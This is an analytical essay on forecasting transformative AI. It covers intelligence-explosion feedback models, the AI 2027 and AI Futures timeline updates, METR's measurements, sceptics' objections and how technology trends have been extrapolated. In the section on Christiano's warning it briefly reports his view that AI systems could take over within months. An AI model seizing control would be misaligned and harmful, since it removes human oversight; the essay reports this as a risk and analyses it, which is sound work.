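The philosopher David Thorstad argued in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024) that supporters of the hypothesis had not given nearly enough evidence for such an extraordinary claim. He expected good ideas to become harder to find, growth to run into physical limits, and any single step that AI could not speed up to hold back the rest. He added that enormous growth in hardware has often brought only steady gains in performance. For example, the ratings of chess programs rose at a roughly constant rate while their computing power grew exponentially.

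Supporters have a reasonable answer to Thorstad's point about ideas. The model already includes it as β, so he would need to show that the return to research is below 1. The chess example depends on the choice of scale. A constant gain in rating means the stronger program keeps beating the weaker one by the same margin, and no one knows whether this is a small or a large gain in research ability.

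His other objections are harder to answer. A single step that AI doesn't speed up can stop an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that both use computing during training, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half of the computing, overall efficiency would only double even if AI eliminated the computing used by the one it can improve. They expect AI to help with some parts of training much more than others, which could produce a spurt of growth that ends when the remaining parts take up most of the computing.

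Supporters can reply that their argument doesn't need growth to continue indefinitely. Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times more efficient, which could have enormous effects even if growth stopped there. Physical limits would have to be quite close to prevent this. Genewein and colleagues expect such frictions to turn the curve into an S-curve eventually, but say nobody knows at what point.

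Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth to infinity is harder than the economists' models suggest. Those models assume that each improvement immediately speeds up further progress, but in practice developers have to train and test each new generation first. If this always takes at least three months, the curve in the top row of the earlier table becomes impossible after the fifth doubling, unless each later generation brings more than a doubling. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it could reach infinity at a finite date only if the time between generations shrank rapidly toward zero. The objection rules out the most extreme curves, but it doesn't rule out several years' worth of progress in a single year.

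In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argued from empirical evidence that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The gap is much smaller in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, in which 9 per cent would have to rise to 15. Naam thinks keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially growing resources. As progress gets harder, companies may need better AI just to stop it slowing down. If so, AI could be doing a large and growing share of the research without causing any visible acceleration.

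Naam published this in September, when he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment of Anthropic six weeks later is evidence against him on that. But his main point was about whether the loop can sustain itself, and the assessment does not show that it can. He also wrote that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be next.

### How AI 2027 turned feedback into a date

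None of these estimates gives a date by itself. To get one, a forecaster has to estimate how much AI speeds up research at each level of ability and how far apart those levels are.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, did this in two stages. It first estimated when AI would match the best human programmers by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. The forecasters thought that each doubling might take less time than the last, partly because AI would already be helping with research. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the forecast reaches even an enormous threshold within a few years.

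For the second stage, they estimated how long a company using only human researchers would need to get from one level of AI to the next, then divided by the speed-up from AI. They thought people would need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. Algorithmic progress would be 5 times as fast with the coder as with people alone, and 25 times as fast with the researcher. If the speed-up rises smoothly between those figures, four years of work takes about five months. In the scenario, the coder arrives in March 2027 and the researcher in August.

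The final steps are short even if the estimates of human time are far off, because each estimate is divided by a large speed-up. If people would need eight years instead of four, the second stage takes about ten months instead of five. The date depends mostly on when the first large speed-up arrives and on whether AI that writes code very quickly also speeds up the rest of research.

The project's later model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because it assumes AI will speed up research less before it can do all the coding. It uses an equation like Jones's and divides research effort into running experiments and choosing good ones, a skill the forecasters call research taste.

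AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added a forecast based on how much AI speeds up programmers. The forecast extrapolates the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1, since a speed-up of 1 means no help. If this excess doubles at regular intervals, a speed-up of 2 becomes 3, then 5, then 9.

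### The AI Futures update of November 2026

Five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen in 2027 after all. They had calculated from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

The figure of 1.7 fits if METR's 80 per cent for AI's share applies to the logarithm of the twofold speed-up, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Other causes then account for the remaining factor of 1.15. The same calculation with METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up gives an AI-caused speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4, before allowing for any doubt about the 80 per cent.

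To speed up overall progress 1.7-fold, staff would have to become much more than 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing. If the pace rises with the square root of staff productivity, for example, they would have to become about 2.9 times as productive. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November had been less than 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions.

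They mainly forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo had given such an AI an even chance of arriving before 2029. The table lists their new estimates.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty |
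| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027, depending on when the speed-up began |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software progress can sustain itself | Sometime in 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

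All the forecasters now think that such an AI will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The agreement in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods depend on recent data from one company, and several depend on METR's estimate in particular. If that estimate is too high, many of the dates are too early. The straight-line extrapolation, which assumes no further acceleration, still gives a date of 2027, so much of the forecast depends on the recent speed and the choice of threshold.

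The February date needs the most caution. The full model gave a 1.7-fold speed-up a very low probability, so keeping only the simulations that produced one leaves a small and unusual set. Filtering this way also treats an uncertain measurement as certain. In the typical remaining simulation, AI in September 2026 already chose experiments as well as a median researcher, but Anthropic's staff told METR that research still advanced mainly through people working with AI's help. When Lifland and colleagues also required the AI-caused speed-up to have been 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the simulations they had kept.

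Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they didn't expect any to change the main conclusions. They thought staff might be overestimating how much AI helps them, but also that several of the simpler methods might give dates that are too late because they ignore further speed-ups from automation. They examined why their earlier model had failed but reached no firm explanation, so it is hard to know whether the corrected model will do better.

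### Christiano's warning and the sceptics

Paul Christiano, who argued in 2021 that progress would be gradual and give plenty of warning, was among the most alarmed. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), he saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Christiano is on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

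Christiano is warning of a possible disaster, which could come before most forecasters expect superhuman researchers, so his warning is not a median date like those in the table. It doesn't quite contradict his earlier view, since weaker systems could still give people advance notice of stronger ones even if each generation arrived within months of the last. But people would have much less time to act on that notice than his earlier arguments suggested.

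Mowshowitz moved in the same direction as the AI Futures Project but not as far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were no deliberate slowdown and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than as a real possibility.

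In his view, most of the evidence was available months earlier, so people who changed their minds in November were correcting an old mistake. He notes on his blog, thezvi, that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's result surprised well-informed people who already took the feedback argument seriously. The feedback may be stronger than they had thought, or the measurement may be too high.

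Other sceptics are unwilling to change their views so much on evidence they can't examine. Mother Jones quotes one who said that METR's report "is missing too much". The magazine also describes the people raising the alarm as a small community, many of whose premises are contested, and says that even most of them expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. Because they read the same reports and discuss them with one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters would be.

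Naam remained unconvinced after the new forecasts. He relies on internal OpenAI figures for how long the real tasks are that its AI completes 80 per cent of the time. That length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend had implied. If the loop were close to sustaining itself across the industry, OpenAI's systems should be getting much better at real research as well as at tests. Naam acknowledges that he has little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, so both findings could be correct.

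## Whether fast progress leads to transformative AI

Someone can accept every measurement of AI progress, including the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, and still doubt that transformative AI is close. AI systems might be improving quickly at things that never add up to a transformation. This is an objection about the direction of progress, a phrase people use for three different questions:

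- **Whether the yardstick leads to the threshold.** A score can keep rising without bringing the forecast outcome any closer.
- **Which abilities are improving and which lag behind.** AI could become superb at programming while remaining poor at something else the transformation requires.
- **Which technologies society chooses to develop.** Companies and governments decide where to put money and talent.

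Economists have long studied where money and talent go. *The Rate and Direction of Inventive Activity* (1962), a book that came out of a 1960 conference, used "rate" to mean how much people invent and "direction" to mean what they invent. Companies mostly invent what they can sell, so research tends to follow large markets and neglect inventions whose benefits the inventor can't charge for. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. This could make the world safer even if nobody can change the overall pace of technology.

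In August 2026, OpenAI restricted research on its most advanced model, GPT-6 Astra, for security reasons. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the computing power the affected research used on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the following week. The research's use of other models rose enough to replace about 85 per cent of that loss, so the company was still doing nearly as much research as before.

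Forecasts based on the speed of progress depend on companies continuing to build AI that could transform the world. That seems safe to assume for the next few years, though governments or the companies themselves could decide to stop it.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, made an early argument from the speed of progress. Their program Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. They also expected machines' abilities to grow rapidly until, "in a visible future", machines could handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

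The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought people inferred too much from first successes of this kind, because they tend to assume that a machine that can do something badly needs only more engineering to do it well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar objection in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), writing that by such reasoning the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward reaching the moon.

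Height is a good measure of the tree climber's progress toward the moon, and he may be climbing faster every minute. But his method stops working at the top of the tree, and his record of heights doesn't show where that is, so one has to know something about trees to know that he won't reach the moon.

A first-step objection can be right about a method and still give a poor forecast, because researchers can change methods. This happened in Bar-Hillel's own field, machine translation. In 1960 he considered the sentence "The box was in the pen", in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A translator has to know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel concluded that no existing or imaginable program could work this out, because it would need an encyclopaedia's worth of knowledge about the world. He was right that the dictionaries and grammar rules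 of the 1950s would not lead to good translation, but language models have since learned the necessary knowledge from text and now handle the sentence easily.

Melanie Mitchell, one of the experts Hanson had questioned, revived the objection in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She argued that people wrongly place narrow and general intelligence on one continuum, and so treat every success, from Deep Blue to GPT-3, as a step toward general AI. In her view, common sense is the obstacle the field keeps meeting. She also pointed out that things people find easy, such as walking down a crowded street, are often the hardest for machines. A forecaster who judges progress by things people find hard, such as chess or exams, will therefore overestimate it.

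Scaling gives some reason to think that current methods could lead to transformative AI. Researchers have applied similar networks to translation, programming, mathematics and ordinary conversation, and the networks have improved at all of them together. Logic Theorist and Deep Blue each handled only one kind of problem. But developers had to add reinforcement learning to get recent gains in programming and mathematics, and those gains are largest where software can check the answer. Mitchell's warning still applies to work that software can't check.

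### AlphaGo's rating and the ARC tests

AlphaGo shows that fast progress on a narrow measure can be weak evidence of general ability. In games such as Go and chess, a player whose Elo rating is D points higher than an opponent's should win with odds of 10^(D/400) to one. DeepMind estimated a rating of 3,144 for the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in October 2015, and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, announced two years later. The gap of 2,041 points implies odds of more than 100,000 to one in AlphaGo Zero's favor.

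Few measures of AI have risen faster than AlphaGo Zero's rating, yet the program could only play Go. Its rating could have kept rising for decades without the program learning to read. The methods behind it were more general than the rating suggested. Within weeks, DeepMind had used them to build a program that also taught itself chess and the Japanese game shogi. But observers could learn this only by trying the methods on other games.

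In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, distinguished skill from intelligence. He defined skill as how well a system performs a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. Developers can achieve high skill at almost any task with enough data or built-in knowledge, so a high score is weak evidence of intelligence unless one also knows how much of each the system was given.

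Chollet built a test, now called ARC-AGI, on which it should be difficult to score well just by training on more data. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and objects, and every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. As AI systems improved, Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, introduced two harder versions. The third version consists of small games without instructions, in which players have to discover the goal.

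| Test | Released | Early leading score | Later leading score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | About 20% (2020) | 76% (December 2024), 98% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 5% | 85% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 63% (September 2026) |

Machines took five years to do well on the first test, eleven months on the second and six months on the third. The six-month figure depends on the software used with the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models.

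The low early scores were a poor guide to whether language models could learn new rules, or at least to what developers could build around such models within a few years. But the later results don't show that AI systems now learn as efficiently as people. The tests' fame gave developers a reason to aim at them, and OpenAI had trained o3, its first model to succeed, on most of the public practice puzzles. Chollet said at the time that passing the test would not amount to AGI. He proposed that the sign of AGI would be that people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. By that standard AGI had not arrived in March 2026, when models scored below 1 per cent on games that people could solve. But AI has been taking less time to catch up with each new test.

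### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the field is taking the wrong approach. He has called large language models an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI, and in September 2026 the French magazine *Alliancy* reported that he still didn't consider them a viable path. He favours systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict how the world will change, then use those predictions to plan.

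One of LeCun's arguments compares the amount of data a child sees with the amount of text a language model trains on. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. When he made the comparison, the largest language models had trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, about one-fiftieth as much. He concludes that text alone can't teach a machine what children learn by looking.

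The comparison leaves out how repetitive visual data are. Most of what a child sees is almost identical to what it saw a moment before, and children born blind still come to understand the world. So the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Developers also now train leading models on images, audio and video, not just text.

LeCun also argued that errors must accumulate when a model writes one piece of a word at a time. If each piece has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n pieces stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in 10,000, that probability is 37 per cent after 10,000 pieces and practically zero after 100,000. The formula holds only if a model can't notice and correct its mistakes. Reasoning models often can, and the growth in METR's time horizons from minutes to many hours would have been very unlikely if the formula described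 them.

The argument from data has held up better. Robots and driving software have improved more slowly than language models, as one would expect if machines learn little about physical movement from text. LeCun's objection is therefore stronger against forecasts of AI that can do physical work than against forecasts of AI that can do research on a computer.

### Which abilities are falling behind

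METR's main time-horizon series covers mostly software, so in July 2025 METR published *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which used nine existing benchmarks to estimate horizons for other kinds of work. These estimates are rougher than those in the main series because most of the benchmarks don't include measurements of how long the tasks take people.

| Kind of task | Time horizon in mid-2025 | Growth |
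| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using ordinary computer programs through the screen | 40 to 100 times shorter than for software | About as fast as for software |
| Driving, measured by Tesla's software | Not directly comparable | Doubling about every 20 months |

METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. For a forecaster, differences in growth rate between fields matter more than the present gaps. A field whose time horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind, a lag of about two years if each doubling takes four months. If its horizon also grows more slowly, the lag keeps increasing.

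In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus wrote that METR's graph is not evidence about general intelligence, such as the ability to watch a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and discuss the main points of its plot sensibly. He also suspected that much of the recent improvement came from tools around the models, such as programs that run and check code, and so might not carry over to other work. METR's comparison partly counters his argument because it found fast growth well outside software, but nearly all the benchmarks it used have answers that software can check.

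If a transformation needs several abilities at once, the slowest of them sets the date. The time left is the largest value of

dᵢ × log2(Hᵢ/hᵢ)

among the necessary abilities, where hᵢ is the present time horizon for ability i, Hᵢ the horizon it has to reach and dᵢ its doubling time. Suppose a transformation requires AI that can do 160-hour tasks of three kinds. The growth rates below resemble METR's, but the starting values are invented, and treating physical work like driving is a guess.

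| Ability | Horizon today | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Time left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing software | 20 hours | 4 months | 3 | 1 year |
| Using ordinary computer programs | 19 minutes | 4 months | 9 | 3 years |
| Physical work | 19 minutes | 20 months | 9 | 15 years |

If progress in software became twice as fast, AI would master software in six months instead of a year, but the transformation would still be 15 years away.

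An average of the three would hide this. The average horizon, taken on a logarithmic scale, must double seven times to reach 160 hours. It doubles 2.2 times a year, so it gets there in about 3.2 years, when the horizon for physical work would be only about 70 minutes. If progress in software were twice as fast, the average would reach 160 hours a year sooner. Any index that combines many tests can rise in this way because a few abilities improve quickly.

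Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion have a good reply, which is that the abilities aren't independent. If AI that masters software takes over AI research after one year, it could speed up progress in everything else. If physical work then improves five times as fast, its remaining 8.4 doublings take 2.8 years, and the transformation is just under four years away. The forecast then depends much less on how slowly robots are improving today, and more on whether skill at software is enough to do AI research and whether faster AI research would help robots that much.

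### Tidy tasks and untidy ones

Even within a single field, tests also differ from real work. Witkin quotes METR's list of ways its tasks were unlike real ones: software could score all of METR's tasks, none involved dealing with other agents, few limited the resources a system could use, and few punished a single mistake severely. Lee adds that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal can change, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the job went well.

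Kwa and colleagues scored each of METR's longer tasks by how many of 16 features of messy real-world work it had. The tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while the researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same rate on messy and tidy ones. This gives some support to extrapolating the trend, but it doesn't show what happens on tasks messier than any in the set.

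In another METR study from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 programming tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests 38 per cent of the time, but reviewers found none of it ready to use. It often lacked documentation or tests of its own, or fell short of the project's standards. A benchmark that used only the automatic tests would have counted all the passing code as successful.

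METR also ran an experiment in early 2025 in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. That result is too old to describe current systems, and repeating the experiment has become difficult. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, so the time each task takes no longer measures AI's contribution well.

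### What AI does inside OpenAI and Google

The AI companies have published better evidence about real work. In November 2026, OpenAI followed its September figures with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which covers the tasks its researchers give to AI agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

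Success varied greatly by type of work. The table combines figures from TechRadar with figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), by the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Type of work | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
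| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models and serving them to users | 25% |

The lowest figures are for software, the field in which AI does best on benchmarks. A project also usually needs several types of work. If an agent working without help had to build infrastructure, write serving code and monitor a training run, and its success at each task were independent of the others, it would succeed at all three about 8 per cent of the time.

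In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the OpenAI figures and similar ones from Google to argue that the best-known forecasts describe a world that doesn't exist. By his estimate, AI achieves an 80% success rate only on real tasks that would take a person up to about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Horizons inferred from ECI scores and METR's data are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. The original *AI 2027* scenario's forecast was more than 100 times too high. Naam also thinks the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown slowly.

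How slowly the time horizon has grown depends on the success rate one chooses. METR's logistic curve, fitted to OpenAI's figures for the two groups of tasks, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months in METR's latest results. The same curves give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so it hardly grew. Two groups of tasks allow only a rough estimate, but they suggest that agents got much better at long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones.

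The 50% horizon is more relevant to how much AI can help researchers, and the 80% horizon to whether it can replace them. A researcher who can quickly recognise a failed attempt may get a lot out of an agent that succeeds half the time, because they can ask it to try again. An agent working unsupervised needs to be far more reliable.

### How forecasters can answer Naam

The November forecasts came out before Naam's essay, so they don't respond to it, but forecasters had already given some answers. Naam acknowledges that METR and the *AI 2027* team expected a gap. METR's human times come from people new to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own code. Dividing the 33-fold gap at OpenAI by those numbers leaves roughly a two- to sevenfold gap, or one to three doublings. The same division reduces the gap at Google to two- to eightfold.

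Errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans could account for some of what remains. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors could shift every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. So a forecaster should trust METR's rate of progress more than the time horizon it reports for any one model, at least on tasks like METR's.

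Forecasters can also point out that even a large gap means only a short delay if growth continues. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at 3.6 months each, and a factor of 100 would take two years. Naam makes the same calculation, which is why he puts so much weight on slow growth. If the real 80% horizon kept doubling only about every 18 months, five doublings would take more than seven years.

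We can't tell from the company's own data how fast that horizon is growing. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If researchers assign harder tasks whenever a new model arrives, the success rate will rise more slowly than the model's ability. It could also rise faster than ability if they learn which requests tend to fail and stop making them. A benchmark avoids this problem by keeping its tasks fixed, but those tasks are less like real work.

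Naam has shown that a time horizon of a working week does not mean that AI can do a week of an expert's job. This weakens forecasts that take the measured horizon at face value, such as those that expect a transformation once it reaches a month. It is less of a problem for forecasts based on how much AI speeds up research, because the speed-up already reflects whatever AI fails to do.

### From ability to effect

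Even an AI system that can do a real job changes little until people use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption will take decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products that companies build with those methods, and the slow adaptation of organisations, professions and laws. Where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine, organisations have good reasons to adopt AI slowly, and regulators often require them to. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they accept that AI may eventually change the world as much as those did.

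Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish having used AI from relying on it. About 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by late 2024, a faster early uptake than the personal computer's. But the survey they cite found that it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Newer figures show companies' use of AI growing steadily, with limited effects so far. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on profits stayed at 37 per cent.

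AI's effects can also shrink between one stage of a job and the next. In research reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent. The programmers released only 30 per cent more software, and downloads did not rise to match. One would expect a 30 per cent gain if writing code were a little over a third of the work needed for a release and AI left the rest unchanged.

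Market indicators can also be read as evidence against slow diffusion. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, writes that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators, while those who expect a transformation listen to people in the industry. But the revenue of AI companies is a market indicator too, and it has been growing several-fold a year. That revenue could still come from a small part of the economy. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few high-return industries. On their benchmark of eleven such fields, including chip design, law and biology, the best model scored 12 per cent.

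### Whether AI research can skip the wait

Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion reply that AI research can advance without wide adoption of AI. A handful of companies do most of the research, they already use their own models every day, and no regulator has to approve an experiment on a computer. AI systems could therefore make themselves far more capable while hospitals and law firms stay as they are. By the time the rest of the economy has to adapt, these forecasters argue, there would be a superintelligence that could do much of that work.

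The reply is convincing about when the feedback could start. Getting from AI research to a transformed economy would still require other steps, such as building factories and testing drugs. The reply also assumes that handing research tasks to AI makes research faster.

Narayanan disputes that assumption. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research work in August 2026, under human supervision, and that fully autonomous AI did none. Narayanan says that delegating a task is different from automating it, that automating tasks is different from automating the whole process, and that even an automated process need not bring faster progress. In his view, people do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. If so, AI could take over every task people can specify, and progress would still depend on how fast people work. For example, he says, software companies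 where AI already writes nearly all the code have sped up moderately and still need their engineers.

He adds that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. Researchers who consult similar models may also end up with similar ideas. Narayanan thinks it is probably too early to tell whether this will affect AI companies.

Data from OpenAI fit his view fairly well. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, and that over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the first half of 2026 needed at least one human intervention. Its staff credited people with most of the important ideas behind its newest models. iXBT reports that the work agents did for each researcher grew elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days of agent time per day. Yet OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the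 ECI since August 2025, only slightly more than the 14 points a year Epoch AI measured for the whole field since late 2024.

METR's finding at Anthropic is the strongest evidence against Narayanan, because it concerns the pace of progress itself and attributes most of the speed-up to AI. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures are both right, handing more tasks to AI has had very different results at two similar companies. Timing may explain part of the difference. Most of OpenAI's increase in agent use is recent, and a model takes months to train, so any benefit may not yet show in its models' scores. One OpenAI researcher said he was better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

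### Being right about the direction and wrong about the date

The philosopher Dan Williams offers a way to sort these disagreements in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He describes three claims that many people in AI safety share: AI will soon automate its own development, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each claim combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go.

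Williams is sceptical of all three as stated, but he thinks the best arguments against them concern only speed and scale. Those arguments might show that AI will speed up research less than people expect, that superintelligence will be uneven, or that its effects will spread gradually, but they don't show that AI won't eventually be transformative. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is of this kind, since a technology that takes decades to spread can still transform the world. So is Naam's, since he expects AI to keep improving.

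Mitchell and LeCun fit less well, because they doubt that current methods lead to human-level AI. Williams could answer that they still accept that human-level AI can be reached, since LeCun is trying to build it with other methods. But a forecast that extrapolates from the progress of language models depends on current methods working. If LeCun is right that they won't, the trend is not evidence of when his alternative will succeed.

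Agreement about direction also does little to support a particular date. Someone who expects AI to transform the world by 2027 and someone who expects it by 2070 can both be directionally correct in Williams's sense. Williams concludes that, since none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, sceptics have to allow that the fast forecasts might be right. He thinks that possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

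## How forecasts based on speed have turned out

Forecasting a transformation from the speed of progress means predicting that a trend will continue and that the transformation will arrive once the trend reaches a certain level. Forecasters have been right about the trend far more often than about the transformation. For example, Moravec's trend in the price of computing lasted long enough to produce, roughly on time, a computer that matched his estimate of the brain's computing power, but nobody has a program that makes that computer do everything a person can.

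### How well technology trends continue

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested extrapolation on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, solar panels and beer, using between 10 and 39 years of unit cost data for each. The paper used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available by some past year and comparing it with what happened next.

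A comparison of six formulas for forecasting the cost of technologies found that the best was Wright's law, under which cost falls by the same percentage each time total production to date doubles. A general version of Moore's law, under which cost falls by the same percentage every year, did nearly as well. The two formulas are almost equivalent when production grows exponentially, as it did for most of the technologies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from the two formulas usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount, so a forecaster learns little when both give the same date. The data also contain few cases in which annual production fell much, so they don't show whether a trend would survive a slump in investment.

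Errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead. Nagy and colleagues measured error on a logarithmic scale and found that the square root of the error rose by about 0.025 for each year further ahead. From data up to 2009, they expected electricity from home solar panels to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two in either direction. For 2030 they expected 2 cents, with a typical error of about a factor of five. Since they forecast a threefold fall in cost over that decade, these errors equal about six years of progress for the 2020 forecast and fifteen for the 2030 one.

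Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explained why errors grow, using a simple model:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock, such as a shortage of materials. Each shock shifts the starting point for every later year, so shocks accumulate. If they have a standard deviation of K, and the forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead is:

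K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend. Misjudging the trend becomes the larger problem when the forecast looks further ahead (τ) than the data go back (m).

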